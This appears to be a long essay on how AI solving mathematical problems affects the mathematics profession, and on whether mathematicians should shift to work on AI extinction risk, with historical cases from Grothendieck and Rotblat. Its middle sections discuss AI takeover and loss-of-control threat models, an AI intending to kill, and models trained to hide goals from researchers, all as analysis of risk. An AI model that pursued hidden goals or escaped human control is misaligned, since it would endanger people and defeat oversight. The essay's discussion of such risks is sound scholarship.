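Other respondents are happier. One gets stuck much less often because AI provides endless suggestions, but has also missed obvious ideas that it didn't suggest. Another gets more done than ever but is "much more pessimistic about the future", because AI may soon be better at the remaining parts of the work too. A third is relaxed about AI taking over problem-solving: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

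That last person would probably enjoy digesting machine proofs, work that Gowers and Tao want mathematicians to value more. Another respondent doubted that a job reduced to digestion would be "very pleasant". The profession could therefore survive in this form and still lose many of its current members, because people who chose mathematics to solve problems might not want to spend their careers explaining machine proofs.

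Claude took half an hour to solve a problem that had stumped Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg. He told Coda Story he was relieved to be no longer stuck but disconcerted by what the machine could do.

AI has also given some mathematicians new things to work on. One of OpenAI's ten results in August was a group that no finite structures can approximate. The result connected two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version that went further. Thom says the new concepts emerged when people engaged with the proof (The Washington Post, *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*; the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI).

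Others carry on as before. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years developing by hand the approach that Buckmaster and Alpöge later built on in their work on fluids. Gamburd recounts that when someone asked Córdoba what he had to set against ChatGPT and Claude, he answered "Yo tengo a Luis" ("I have Luis").

### Papers and credit

Mathematicians who dislike AI are evidently using it anyway. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In 6% of the August papers, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

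These figures measure only disclosed AI use. The Leiden authors asked for disclosure in June, so part of the rise may come from people reporting what they were already doing. One survey respondent doubts colleagues' honesty about AI, and if that respondent is right, some use is still undisclosed. But a change this large in seven months is hard to explain without a real increase in use.

arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before publication, has changed its rules in response to the flood of papers. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension, and Avigad notes that the site has limited people to two papers a month.

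Mathematicians and companies still disagree about who counts as the author of a machine's proof. The Leiden document calls for credit and responsibility to stay with people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The choice matters in practice because readers who can't follow a proof need somebody to ask. One young researcher in the survey has been stuck for weeks because they can't understand the statement of the main theorem in a fully AI-generated paper that bears on their project. None of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly.

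### Students, posts and money

In November, Dartmouth College suspended admissions to its mathematics doctorate for 2027–28. The programme usually takes seven to nine students a year, and the college won't read the applications it has already received. Its official reason is a review of the department. An unnamed professor there blamed the college's change of priorities and falling federal support for theoretical research. He also said that AI was undermining the traditional training of mathematicians, and that administrators were bound to ask why they should keep paying for it. He put the cost at $500,000 or more per student over five years, which comes to about $4 million for an intake of eight. These details come from a Chinese report by 封面新闻 (2026), *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生*.

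George Washington University paused its mathematics doctorate and four other programmes for 2026–27 to save money, and it plans to offer funded places again in autumn 2027. Neither case shows that a university has closed a programme because of AI, but both show how easily a university short of money can stop training mathematicians. Such a university could also cite AI as a reason to stop.

Across all subjects, 55 American research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than the year before. They had chosen most of those students before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, so this year's mathematical results don't explain the drop. According to survey data quoted by LaChance (2026) in *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year*, a post on a conservative blog, applications from abroad fell by 21% while domestic ones rose by 3%, which points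 to causes such as immigration policy and money.

There are no comparable figures yet for mathematics posts or grants, and nobody seems to have counted the advisers who have stopped taking students. But a White House report, which two of the Leiden authors pointed out to Understanding AI, already proposes moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study. A survey respondent expects universities to weigh $2,000 of computing for a professor against $40,000 a year for a postdoc.

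Departments are also thinking about what to train and hire people for. In September, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard to recommend changes to doctoral programmes (Harvard CMSA, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and less on papers alone. This matters to students now because some avoid AI in order to learn, and they compete for jobs with people who use it to publish more.

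### The next two seasons

Students applying this winter for doctorates that start in autumn 2027 are the first to apply since AI began solving famous problems. Many have prepared for years and may apply regardless. Students will have had more time to change their plans by the following winter, so the number who apply then will be a better indication of whether young people still want to become mathematicians. Hiring may also be slow to change, since universities often plan posts well in advance.

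Counting applications and places separately will be important. If applications hold up while places fall, students still want to do mathematics but universities are funding fewer places. If applications fall first, the problem is closer to the collapse that Gowers fears. Comparing mathematics with history or chemistry at the same universities would help to separate the effects of AI from those of budget cuts and visa rules, which affect every department. The records could also show how many new mathematics PhDs take academic posts in 2027 and 2028, for comparison with what the survey's respondents predicted about themselves.

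Such records won't show why people leave, though, and some will leave for reasons other than AI making mathematics less rewarding. One respondent said they would switch to AI safety if they became worried enough about existential risk and thought they could help. Another found it hard to worry about whether mathematics would be rewarding in ten years when they were more worried about "whether there will be people to do math".

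## Whether the survival of the species comes before a discipline

In the dialogue by Koberda and Kontorovich, Kontorovich sets extinction aside, since it would make the number of research mathematicians moot.

His remark could support two claims. One is that every discipline depends on human survival, since without people there are no mathematicians, historians or chess players. The other is that people should therefore work less on their disciplines and more on survival.

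The claim that human survival is a precondition for mathematics is close to a truism, but under the wide form of the Solved Axiom, machines could go on proving theorems after humans were extinct. Someone who thinks the point of mathematics is its results would then have to say that mathematics had survived. Extinction ends mathematics only if mathematics is something that people do or understand, as MacIntyre and Thurston thought.

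The claim about people's time doesn't follow from this alone. Breathable air is also a precondition of mathematics, but no mathematician should retrain to protect it, because it isn't in danger. Food would run out quickly if nobody farmed, but enough people already do. A precondition gives you a reason to change your work only if it is under threat, you could help to protect it, and that help would be worth more than the work you gave up. The young mathematician who would switch to AI safety if worried enough and convinced they could help had recognized the first two of these conditions.

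### What AI researchers think

The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction gave no probability, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to estimate one for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in any of six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 people took part. Each answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

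| What might cause it | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

The answers don't fit together well. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction through advances in AI generally, yet the people asked about losing control gave a median twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events. A median of 5% shows that many AI researchers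 take the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure the risk itself.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Its *FAQ*, by the survey's leader, argues that worried researchers didn't inflate the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and the median was also 5% among people who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but people who have hardly thought about a question may not be good judges of it. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and says the results are coming soon.

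The survey also offers a rare check on these researchers' forecasts. They expected AI to take 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. This undermines the comforting thought that very capable AI is decades away. It doesn't mean that the researchers also underestimated the danger, since a machine that is good at mathematics need not be a threat to anyone.

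Other groups give very different numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The heads of AI companies have mentioned 10% to 25%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% before it began, presumably in part because worried people were more likely to come.

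Researchers can also think AI has a substantial chance of ending humanity and still worry more about something else. In a survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of respondents named existential threat when asked what worried them most, though more mentioned controlling future AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts society from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

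Readers can easily mistake estimates of lesser disasters for estimates of extinction. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a million deaths, or one person in 8,000, counted as catastrophic, and so did a financial loss of $100 billion. The survey by Grace and colleagues has a milder form of this problem because it combines extinction with disempowerment, and people could still do mathematics if machines ran the world but left them alone.

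### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many of them tone this down for the press.

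Other researchers soon gave their own estimates, several of which Klainerman lists in a note. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control very soon.

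Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they cover different periods and depend on different assumptions. The researchers also volunteered them, and colleagues who expect no disaster had less reason to post that week. But people at AI companies see models that the public doesn't. Coxon also gave up his job, which makes it likely that he means what he says, though not that he is right.

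Employees of leading AI developers had already raised this worry. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research.

People who hear such warnings often ask how AI could actually kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. (Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans, and this is the same Tsimerman who expects AI to surpass mathematicians.) They have five categories:

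- nobody intends to kill
- states do
- institutions, such as companies, do
- individuals do
- AI itself does

The list was built to cover every possibility, so it can't show that any of them is likely. It does help identify which ones an argument against extinction would rule out.

### Klainerman's case against the warnings

Klainerman thinks forecasts that AI will soon kill us all are as irresponsible as Tsimerman's forecast about mathematics. He traces them to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who predicted that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, after which humans would no longer be able to understand the world. The supposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one at an accelerating rate.

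Klainerman grants that some systems already improve themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests the changes. But people chose the goals and the tests, and he thinks this is a long way from a process that sustains itself. He compares building such a process to making life in the laboratory. Biologists have produced many of a cell's components over the last seventy years, but they still can't assemble a living cell from simple chemicals, because the processes have to keep one another going. He thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion need to explain how a machine that optimizes a given score could keep producing new conceptual frameworks.

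Klainerman's demand for an explanation is reasonable, and the analogy is a useful reminder that having the parts isn't the same as having the whole. But companies can speed up AI research without removing people from it. If engineers still choose the goals while AI does nearly all the work, progress could be very fast without being autonomous in his sense.

Extinction may not require new concepts either. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without inventing any chess theory. An AI that could only combine known techniques extremely well might help someone design a pathogen, which falls under Critch and Tsimerman's category of individuals. Klainerman argues mainly against the category in which AI itself intends to kill. He agrees that people's use of AI to exercise force or concentrate power deserves immediate attention, and that failures of control matter even without malice. But he calls the fear of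 extinction widely exaggerated.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that earlier disappointments made academic AI researchers wary of speculation, and that they are still more cautious than others about the future. But it is now very hard to find a concrete task they are sure AI won't manage soon. That weakens any case for safety that depends on AI's limits, though it leaves open what AI would do with its abilities.

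### What would count as evidence

It might seem best to wait and see whether anything happens. Suppose you think it equally likely that the risk over the next 15 years is 5% or 0.01%. If people are still here in 2041, the 5% view gave this outcome a probability of 0.95 and the 0.01% view gave it 0.9999. Your confidence in the 5% view should therefore fall from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9999) ≈ 48.7%.

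Survival would tell you almost nothing about which view was right, so the useful evidence has to come from earlier steps.

Klainerman's doubts about self-improvement are testable. He would be largely right if companies withdrew people from AI research and progress slowed drastically, and wrong if several generations of AI each designed a better successor without people setting the goals or the tests.

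Researchers can test control separately by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and seeing whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. It would be reassuring if they reliably succeeded with the most capable models, and alarming if models got better at hiding such goals faster than people got better at finding them. For deliberate killings, the relevant evidence would be whether AI lets small groups make weapons that only states can make now.

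None of this would produce a precise probability. But someone deciding what to work on may only need to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or to one in a million, and whether her work would change it.

### Peace and two wars

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of all people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The war with survivors is worse than peace, and the war without survivors is worse still. Parfit asks which of these two differences is greater.

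A war that killed 99 percent of today's 8 billion people would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. If you count only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is much greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater, but he thought they were wrong. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If 80 million people survived, they could eventually rebuild, and most of history would still be ahead.

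Parfit mentions two groups who would agree with him. One wants as much happiness as possible, and nearly all possible happiness lies in the future. The other cares most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, whose greatest achievements are probably still to come. Someone devoted to mathematics therefore has her own reason to fear extinction more than other disasters. But Parfit was writing when only people could achieve such things. If machines could carry on with the sciences, this reason would apply only if she cared about *human* achievement or understanding.

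In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about most people and found support for it. Fewer than a quarter of the Americans in their basic condition thought the greater difference was between near-extinction and extinction. When the researchers asked others to imagine that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future, about three quarters thought so.

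The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the future in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose that a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and that each lives for 100 years. The number of future lives is then

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶,

or ten million billion. By this count, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom concludes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should mainly try to prevent extinction and other disasters that would permanently ruin its prospects.

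### One in a billion

Suppose a mathematician could cut the risk of human extinction by one in a billion if she spent her career on that instead of on topology. The odds are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. With 8 billion people alive, she would save 8 lives on average. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count as much as present ones, she would save 10 million.

| Cut in risk from one career | Lives saved, counting only people alive now | Lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
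|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 |

She could also stay in topology and give away $10,000 a year for 40 years. If a good health charity saves a life for about $5,000, she would save 80 people. Counting only people alive now, that does ten times as much good as switching careers would if it cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Switching would have to cut the risk by one in 100 million to do as much good as donating. Counting all future people, switching does far more good even if it cuts the risk by only one in a trillion.

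The odds could be much better than one in a billion. If 10,000 people could cut the risk by one percentage point, each would cut it by one in a million on average, and switching would save more people than giving even if future people didn't count. But her work could also do harm, for example by helping companies build more powerful AI sooner. If she has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved falls from 8 to 1.6.

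Whether future people count is a philosophical question. Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy and not about creating more happy people. On that view, people who never exist lose nothing, and extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. A compromise that gives each future life 1% of the weight of a present one still leaves the equivalent of 100,000 present lives.

Bostrom's figure also depends on an empirical assumption, that if people survive AI, they will last a billion years. David Thorstad has pointed out that pessimists about risk shouldn't expect this. If humanity has a 1% chance of being wiped out in every century, it will last about 100 more centuries on average. With a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹¹ future lives, and the mathematician saves 100 of them instead of 10 million. To get 10 million, you have to assume that the danger is temporary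 and that later centuries will be extremely safe.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem with a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always raise the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

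One in a billion is the amount by which one person might reduce the risk, not the size of the risk itself, though it resembles the tiny probabilities in Pascalian arguments. A million people who each cut the risk by that amount would together cut it by 0.1 percentage points. Voting is similar in that Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, yet few people would call the case for voting Pascalian.

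This reply works only if the danger is fairly likely and the work does some good, so it wouldn't defend every use of such arithmetic. Bostrom also considers a future in which minds run on computers throughout space, with at least 10⁵² lives. With that figure, a one in 10³⁰ chance of helping would outweigh everything anyone has ever done for people now alive. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the method is flawed than to follow it, though philosophers disagree about what the flaw is.

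### People alive now

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, objects that speculative claims about the distant future are overriding the interests and freedoms of people living today. Klainerman reports that Sankar thinks an equation doesn't turn "disputed moral judgments and uncertain prophecies" into scientific facts. Sankar compares those who claim authority on this basis to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that felt entitled to direct everyone else because it thought it understood where history was going.

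The case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on counting people in the distant future, though. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, all among people now alive. Even a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Sankar could still dispute the probabilities, as Klainerman does.

His point about authority is better. A government that closed mathematics departments and assigned their staff to AI safety would override people's freedom based on a guess. But this objection hardly applies to a mathematician who chooses to change her own career.

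### When everyone switches

The value of one more person working on extinction risk depends on how many already do. Suppose that every doubling of their number cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If there are 1,000, the next person cuts it by about 1.4 in a million, which in expectation saves about 11,500 of the people now alive. If there are a million, the next person cuts it by about 1.4 in a billion and saves 11 or 12. The mathematician would then do more good by staying in topology and giving to charity.

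Because of diminishing returns, survival could matter more than mathematics without every mathematician having a reason to leave the field. People also differ in how useful they would be. Someone who understands machine learning might contribute as much as many topologists combined, and a topologist who could only do routine work might add nothing.

But the argument is much weaker if future people count as much as people alive today. The millionth person to join the field would still save 14 million of the future lives Bostrom estimates, so hardly anyone would be free to do anything else until the field was so crowded that newcomers hindered the work.

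In the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do. A mathematician who finds the warnings convincing has the same problem. If nobody can describe a useful job for her, the expected value of leaving mathematics may be close to zero, however great the danger is.

### Permission to do something else

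A mathematician may not have a duty to switch to work on AI risk, even if switching would do more good. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that people's lives get their meaning from projects they are deeply committed to, and that it is absurd to ask someone to drop these whenever a calculation shows that doing so would do more good. On this view, a mathematician may stay in topology without having to prove that it saves lives. Some people have switched to work on AI risk, and C. S. Lewis defended continuing to study during a war in a 1939 sermon to Oxford students, but neither fact settles whether a mathematician has a duty to switch.

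The permission must have limits. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that if you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in even if it ruins your clothes. A mathematician who let the child drown because she was in the middle of a proof would have no excuse. But spending an hour on a rescue asks much less of her than giving up her career. The child will also almost certainly die without her, whereas she can only guess how much she would affect the risk of extinction.

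We could combine these intuitions by letting people give their own projects extra but limited weight, say a hundred times what an impartial observer would give them. A mathematician could then decline to switch to work on human survival if switching would save 8 expected lives, and perhaps 80, but hardly if it would save 10 million. So whether she may stay in mathematics also depends on the odds and on how much future people count. Her project may itself depend on other people's survival, if Samuel Scheffler is right about how much we rely on others living after us.

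### Absolute and weighted priority

"Survival comes first" can mean that preventing extinction always outranks everything else. On that reading, even the smallest reduction in the risk would be worth any sacrifice. We would have to ban a drug that would end malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, if it also raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Even if all of Bostrom's future people count, the added risk means an expected loss of only 10,000 lives, so by his own arithmetic we should allow the drug. Bostrom treats his advice to minimize such risks as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

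Absolute priority would also leave no room for mathematics, except as training or rest for people who work on survival. And because almost anything might slightly raise or lower the risk, people would spend their lives chasing effects nobody can estimate.

Survival can also come first in the sense that extinction counts as far worse than other losses. A large enough loss elsewhere can still outweigh a small enough change in the risk of extinction. The signatories of the 2023 statement asked for something like this when they called reducing the risk of extinction from AI one global priority among others.

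Weighted priority doesn't require everyone to do the same thing. In a department of 40 mathematicians, two who know machine learning might leave to work on AI safety, and a few others might give it a day a month. All 40 could spend an afternoon writing to their representatives in support of the monitoring and slowdown tools that the AI companies' own employees have asked for. Most of the department's time would still go to mathematics. A higher risk, or better evidence that mathematicians can help, would justify moving more of them to safety work.

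The November paper on recursive self-improvement mentions that some AI researchers expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, yet seem to live as before. Any who also think this could kill everyone are acting wrongly if survival has absolute priority. If it has weighted priority, those who have looked for something useful to do and found nothing are excused, though that excuse is more plausible for a topologist than for someone who builds the models.

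## Scholars who faced the choice between their work and survival

Other scholars have had to decide what to do with their work when they thought that humanity, or the people around them, might not survive. Their histories show what motivated them, what they gave up and what they were able to do, but not whether they chose rightly, because nobody knows what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The sample is also biased, since biographers are unlikely to write about a physicist who worried for a while and then went back to physics.

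### Grothendieck and the army's money

Alexander Grothendieck is the closest precedent for a mathematician wondering today whether to leave the subject. In the 1960s he rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES) near Paris. Jackson's *Comme Appelé du Néant* quotes a colleague who remembered him working on the foundations of algebraic geometry twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for ten years.

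In November 1969 Grothendieck learned by chance that the institute had been taking money from the French military for three years. By Jackson's account, the money never exceeded about 5% of the budget and came with no conditions. Grothendieck tried to get the institute to refuse it for good. When he couldn't get a guarantee, he resigned in a letter dated 25 May 1970. None of the other professors resigned with him, not even Pierre Deligne, whom the institute had hired largely on Grothendieck's recommendation.

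In *How I Became a Militant* (1970), Grothendieck explains why he objected to military funding. Many of his colleagues were outraged by the wars in Algeria and Vietnam but accepted military grants, which they said left them free to think and work as they liked. He didn't deny that, but he complained that by taking the money they made the military look respectable.

So he didn't leave the institute to save humanity. He writes that at one point, when the dispute seemed to be working itself out, he was already preparing to return entirely to research. He came to see survival as "the principal problem of our time" only after the shock of having to abandon the place where he had done his best work. The expected-value argument for changing careers played no part in this, since he had already lost his place in mathematics when he went looking for something more important.

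The dangers he saw were nuclear war, the arms industry and ecological damage from careless use of technology. In June 1970 he told an audience of hundreds at Orsay that, given these threats, mathematical research was "harmful". In July, at a summer school in Montreal, he and a few others founded Survivre ("Survive"), a group to fight for the survival of the human species and of life in general. By August it had 25 members, including his son and his mother-in-law.

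### Four recruits

That September nearly 3,000 mathematicians met in Nice for their international congress, and Grothendieck expected many of them to join. *Chapter 5. After resigning from the IHES, 1970*, from Winfried Scharlau's biography, describes him walking around the packed hall with his brochures during the Fields Medal ceremony. He put them down to give the speech honouring Heisuke Hironaka, one of the winners, then went back to handing them out. In the printed version of the speech, he says that algebraic geometry "will come to an end if our species disappears in the coming decades", which he thought more and more likely. Kontorovich sets extinction aside for much the same reason, but Grothendieck concluded that preventing it should come before mathematics.

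About 300 people came to a discussion of the group's aims. Four joined, and the group collected 1,300 francs.

Grothendieck also confronted the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, who had lectured on a theory that applied to one aeroplane pursuing another. He asked Pontryagin whether it wouldn't be better to give up research with military applications, however interesting it was. Pontryagin eventually answered that all mathematics could have military uses, so mathematicians couldn't concern themselves with applications. That conclusion goes too far. Hardy can be forgiven for not foreseeing the uses of number theory, but a theory of aerial pursuit has an obvious military use.

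Deligne later suggested that his teacher, Grothendieck, failed as an activist because he expected proof that the problems were real to change things, as it does in mathematics. The mathematician Ivar Ekeland repeats this explanation in an essay translated by Leinster (2014), in *Grothendieck’s Activism And What It Says About The World*. Ekeland adds that nobody can check a political claim the way even the most junior person in the seminar could check what Grothendieck said.

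Grothendieck's manner didn't help either. In 1972 NATO paid for a summer school in Antwerp, and several mathematicians who objected had persuaded a NATO representative to come and debate the funding in public. Grothendieck, who didn't know about the arrangement, interrupted the opening speech and took over the podium. The representative heard about this and refused to come. Pierre Cartier, who had helped to arrange the debate, told Jackson that most of the audience had probably agreed with Grothendieck's politics.

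### The question at CERN

On 27 January 1972, Grothendieck gave a lecture at CERN, the European centre for nuclear research, titled *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* ("Are we going to continue scientific research?") (Grothendieck, 1972). He told the hundreds of physicists and technicians there that he had given up research a year and a half earlier, except for what he needed to earn a living.

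He argued that none of the great threats to human survival would exist in its present form if science had not advanced since 1900. He thought science was an important cause of these threats, though not the only one.

He had also been asking his colleagues why they did research. Many found the question so strange that they wouldn't consider it. Those who answered usually said that they enjoyed it, and sometimes that they were paid to do it. Enjoyment had been his own main reason, but he now thought he had enjoyed research largely because everyone told him it was noble. Enjoyment also couldn't explain why the public paid for research, since nobody funds people to become extremely good at marbles.

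The enjoyment wasn't evenly shared, either. He had been astonished to learn that most scientists he spoke to found research a burden, because they had to keep producing papers to get a job, then to be promoted, and then to be seen as still competitive. His own students hadn't told him this until he left. The people who confided in a famous critic of science were probably unhappier than average, so it is doubtful that most scientists felt this way. Still, his account is a reason for caution about the testimony of people like Thurston, because the internal goods of mathematics may be much easier to enjoy at the top of the profession.

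Grothendieck's argument about danger goes further than the claim that mathematicians should spend their time on something more urgent. If research makes extinction more likely, a researcher helps by stopping, whatever she does instead. This is plausible for someone who designs weapons or helps a company train more powerful models. It is much weaker for Grothendieck's own mathematics, which he admitted had seemed very far from any practical use. And if all researchers stopped, nobody would be studying the ecological damage he was worried about.

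### What became of him and his cause

Grothendieck lost a great deal by putting survival before mathematics. He had a visiting post at the Collège de France for two years. When he applied for a permanent chair in mathematics there, he made it plain that he would give up the subject for "the imperatives of survival". The college turned him down, a decision his friend Jean-Pierre Serre, who taught there, thought was right. His marriage broke up, and so did the two communes he started. From 1973 until he retired in 1988 he held a post in Montpellier, where few of the students could follow him.

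Grothendieck never managed to stop doing mathematics, though. Leila Schneps, interviewed in CNRS News' *Alexandre Grothendieck, a committed genius* (2024), counts 1970 to 1991 as his third major period of research. But he mostly wrote down ideas without finishing the proofs, and few people worked with him, with only one participant in one of his seminars in 1980–81.

Other mathematicians continued to develop algebraic geometry after Grothendieck left. In 1973 Deligne proved the last of the Weil conjectures, which had inspired much of Grothendieck's work. Grothendieck was disappointed with the proof because it got around the deeper theory he had hoped to develop. Three decades later, Deligne said that nobody had yet overcome the main obstacle to that theory. Grothendieck might have done so if he had stayed, though he had already tried very hard and failed.

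Jackson judges that Survivre was too small and diffuse to have much influence, and says it petered out after Grothendieck left Paris in 1973. *Bourbakists in politics. The movement survive and live* (Pessis, 2024) follows it to 1975, when it dissolved itself. By then it had turned from military funding of science to campaigning against nuclear power, and had helped political ecology to emerge in France. Its magazine had a print run of more than 10,000 and sold out quickly. So Grothendieck found an audience among people he had never met, though he failed to win over his fellow mathematicians. Humanity has survived the decades he feared, but this is weak evidence about how dangerous they were or whether he made them safer.

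Ekeland asks what use mathematics is when the survival of the species is in question, and admits he has no answer. As one reader replied, a cook or a web designer could ask the same thing, which suggests that mathematicians have no special duty to stop working. They might still have a special ability to help, as some physicists did.

### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. He thought only the threat of retaliation would keep Hitler from using it. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says that he came to doubt whether he should be there, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, so he resigned and went back to England.

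According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that security officers accused him of being a spy and that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. The officers also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't persuade anyone else to follow. The United States dropped two atomic bombs the next August. Much of this story comes from *Leaving the bomb project*, an essay Rotblat (1985) wrote forty years later.

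Rotblat continued to work in physics at a medical college and hospital, where he helped to advance radiotherapy, the treatment of cancer with radiation. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) covers both halves of his life. He also used his knowledge of bombs after fallout from an American test showered a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. From the fallout's radioactivity, he worked out that the new hydrogen bomb produced far more fallout than the authorities admitted. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was already alarmed about nuclear war and decided to write a public warning.

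Albert Einstein signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto shortly before he died in April 1955, and Russell read it to the press in London that July. Its best-known line is "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest." The eleven signatories, including Rotblat, spoke as "members of the species Man" and asked people to set aside their feelings about communism long enough to see that everyone was in danger.

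The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, so the "rest" that people were to forget did not include science. In 1957 a group of 22 from ten countries, on both sides of the Cold War, met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Rotblat writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that he and his colleagues expected the meeting to break up in disagreement, but they agreed on the main points and decided to keep meeting. He thinks this was largely because they knew each other's research and trusted each other's integrity.

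Their scientific reputations therefore made the conference possible, and most of them had kept those reputations by staying in science. Grothendieck's reputation was at least as great, but his subject gave him no special knowledge of weapons. Rotblat was also more careful with his credibility. When the Soviet government invited the Pugwash group to a congress on disarmament in 1960, he persuaded it not to go, because he expected a propaganda exercise that would discredit the group in the West.

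Rotblat and the Pugwash organization shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the danger of nuclear war. It is hard to say how much those efforts helped, because governments had their own reasons to avoid such a war.

### Lewis's sermon

C. S. Lewis, who taught English literature at Oxford and had been wounded in the First World War, argued that students should continue their studies in wartime. In October 1939, seven weeks after Britain declared war on Germany, he preached a sermon called "Learning in War-Time" to students who wondered whether they should still be reading old books.

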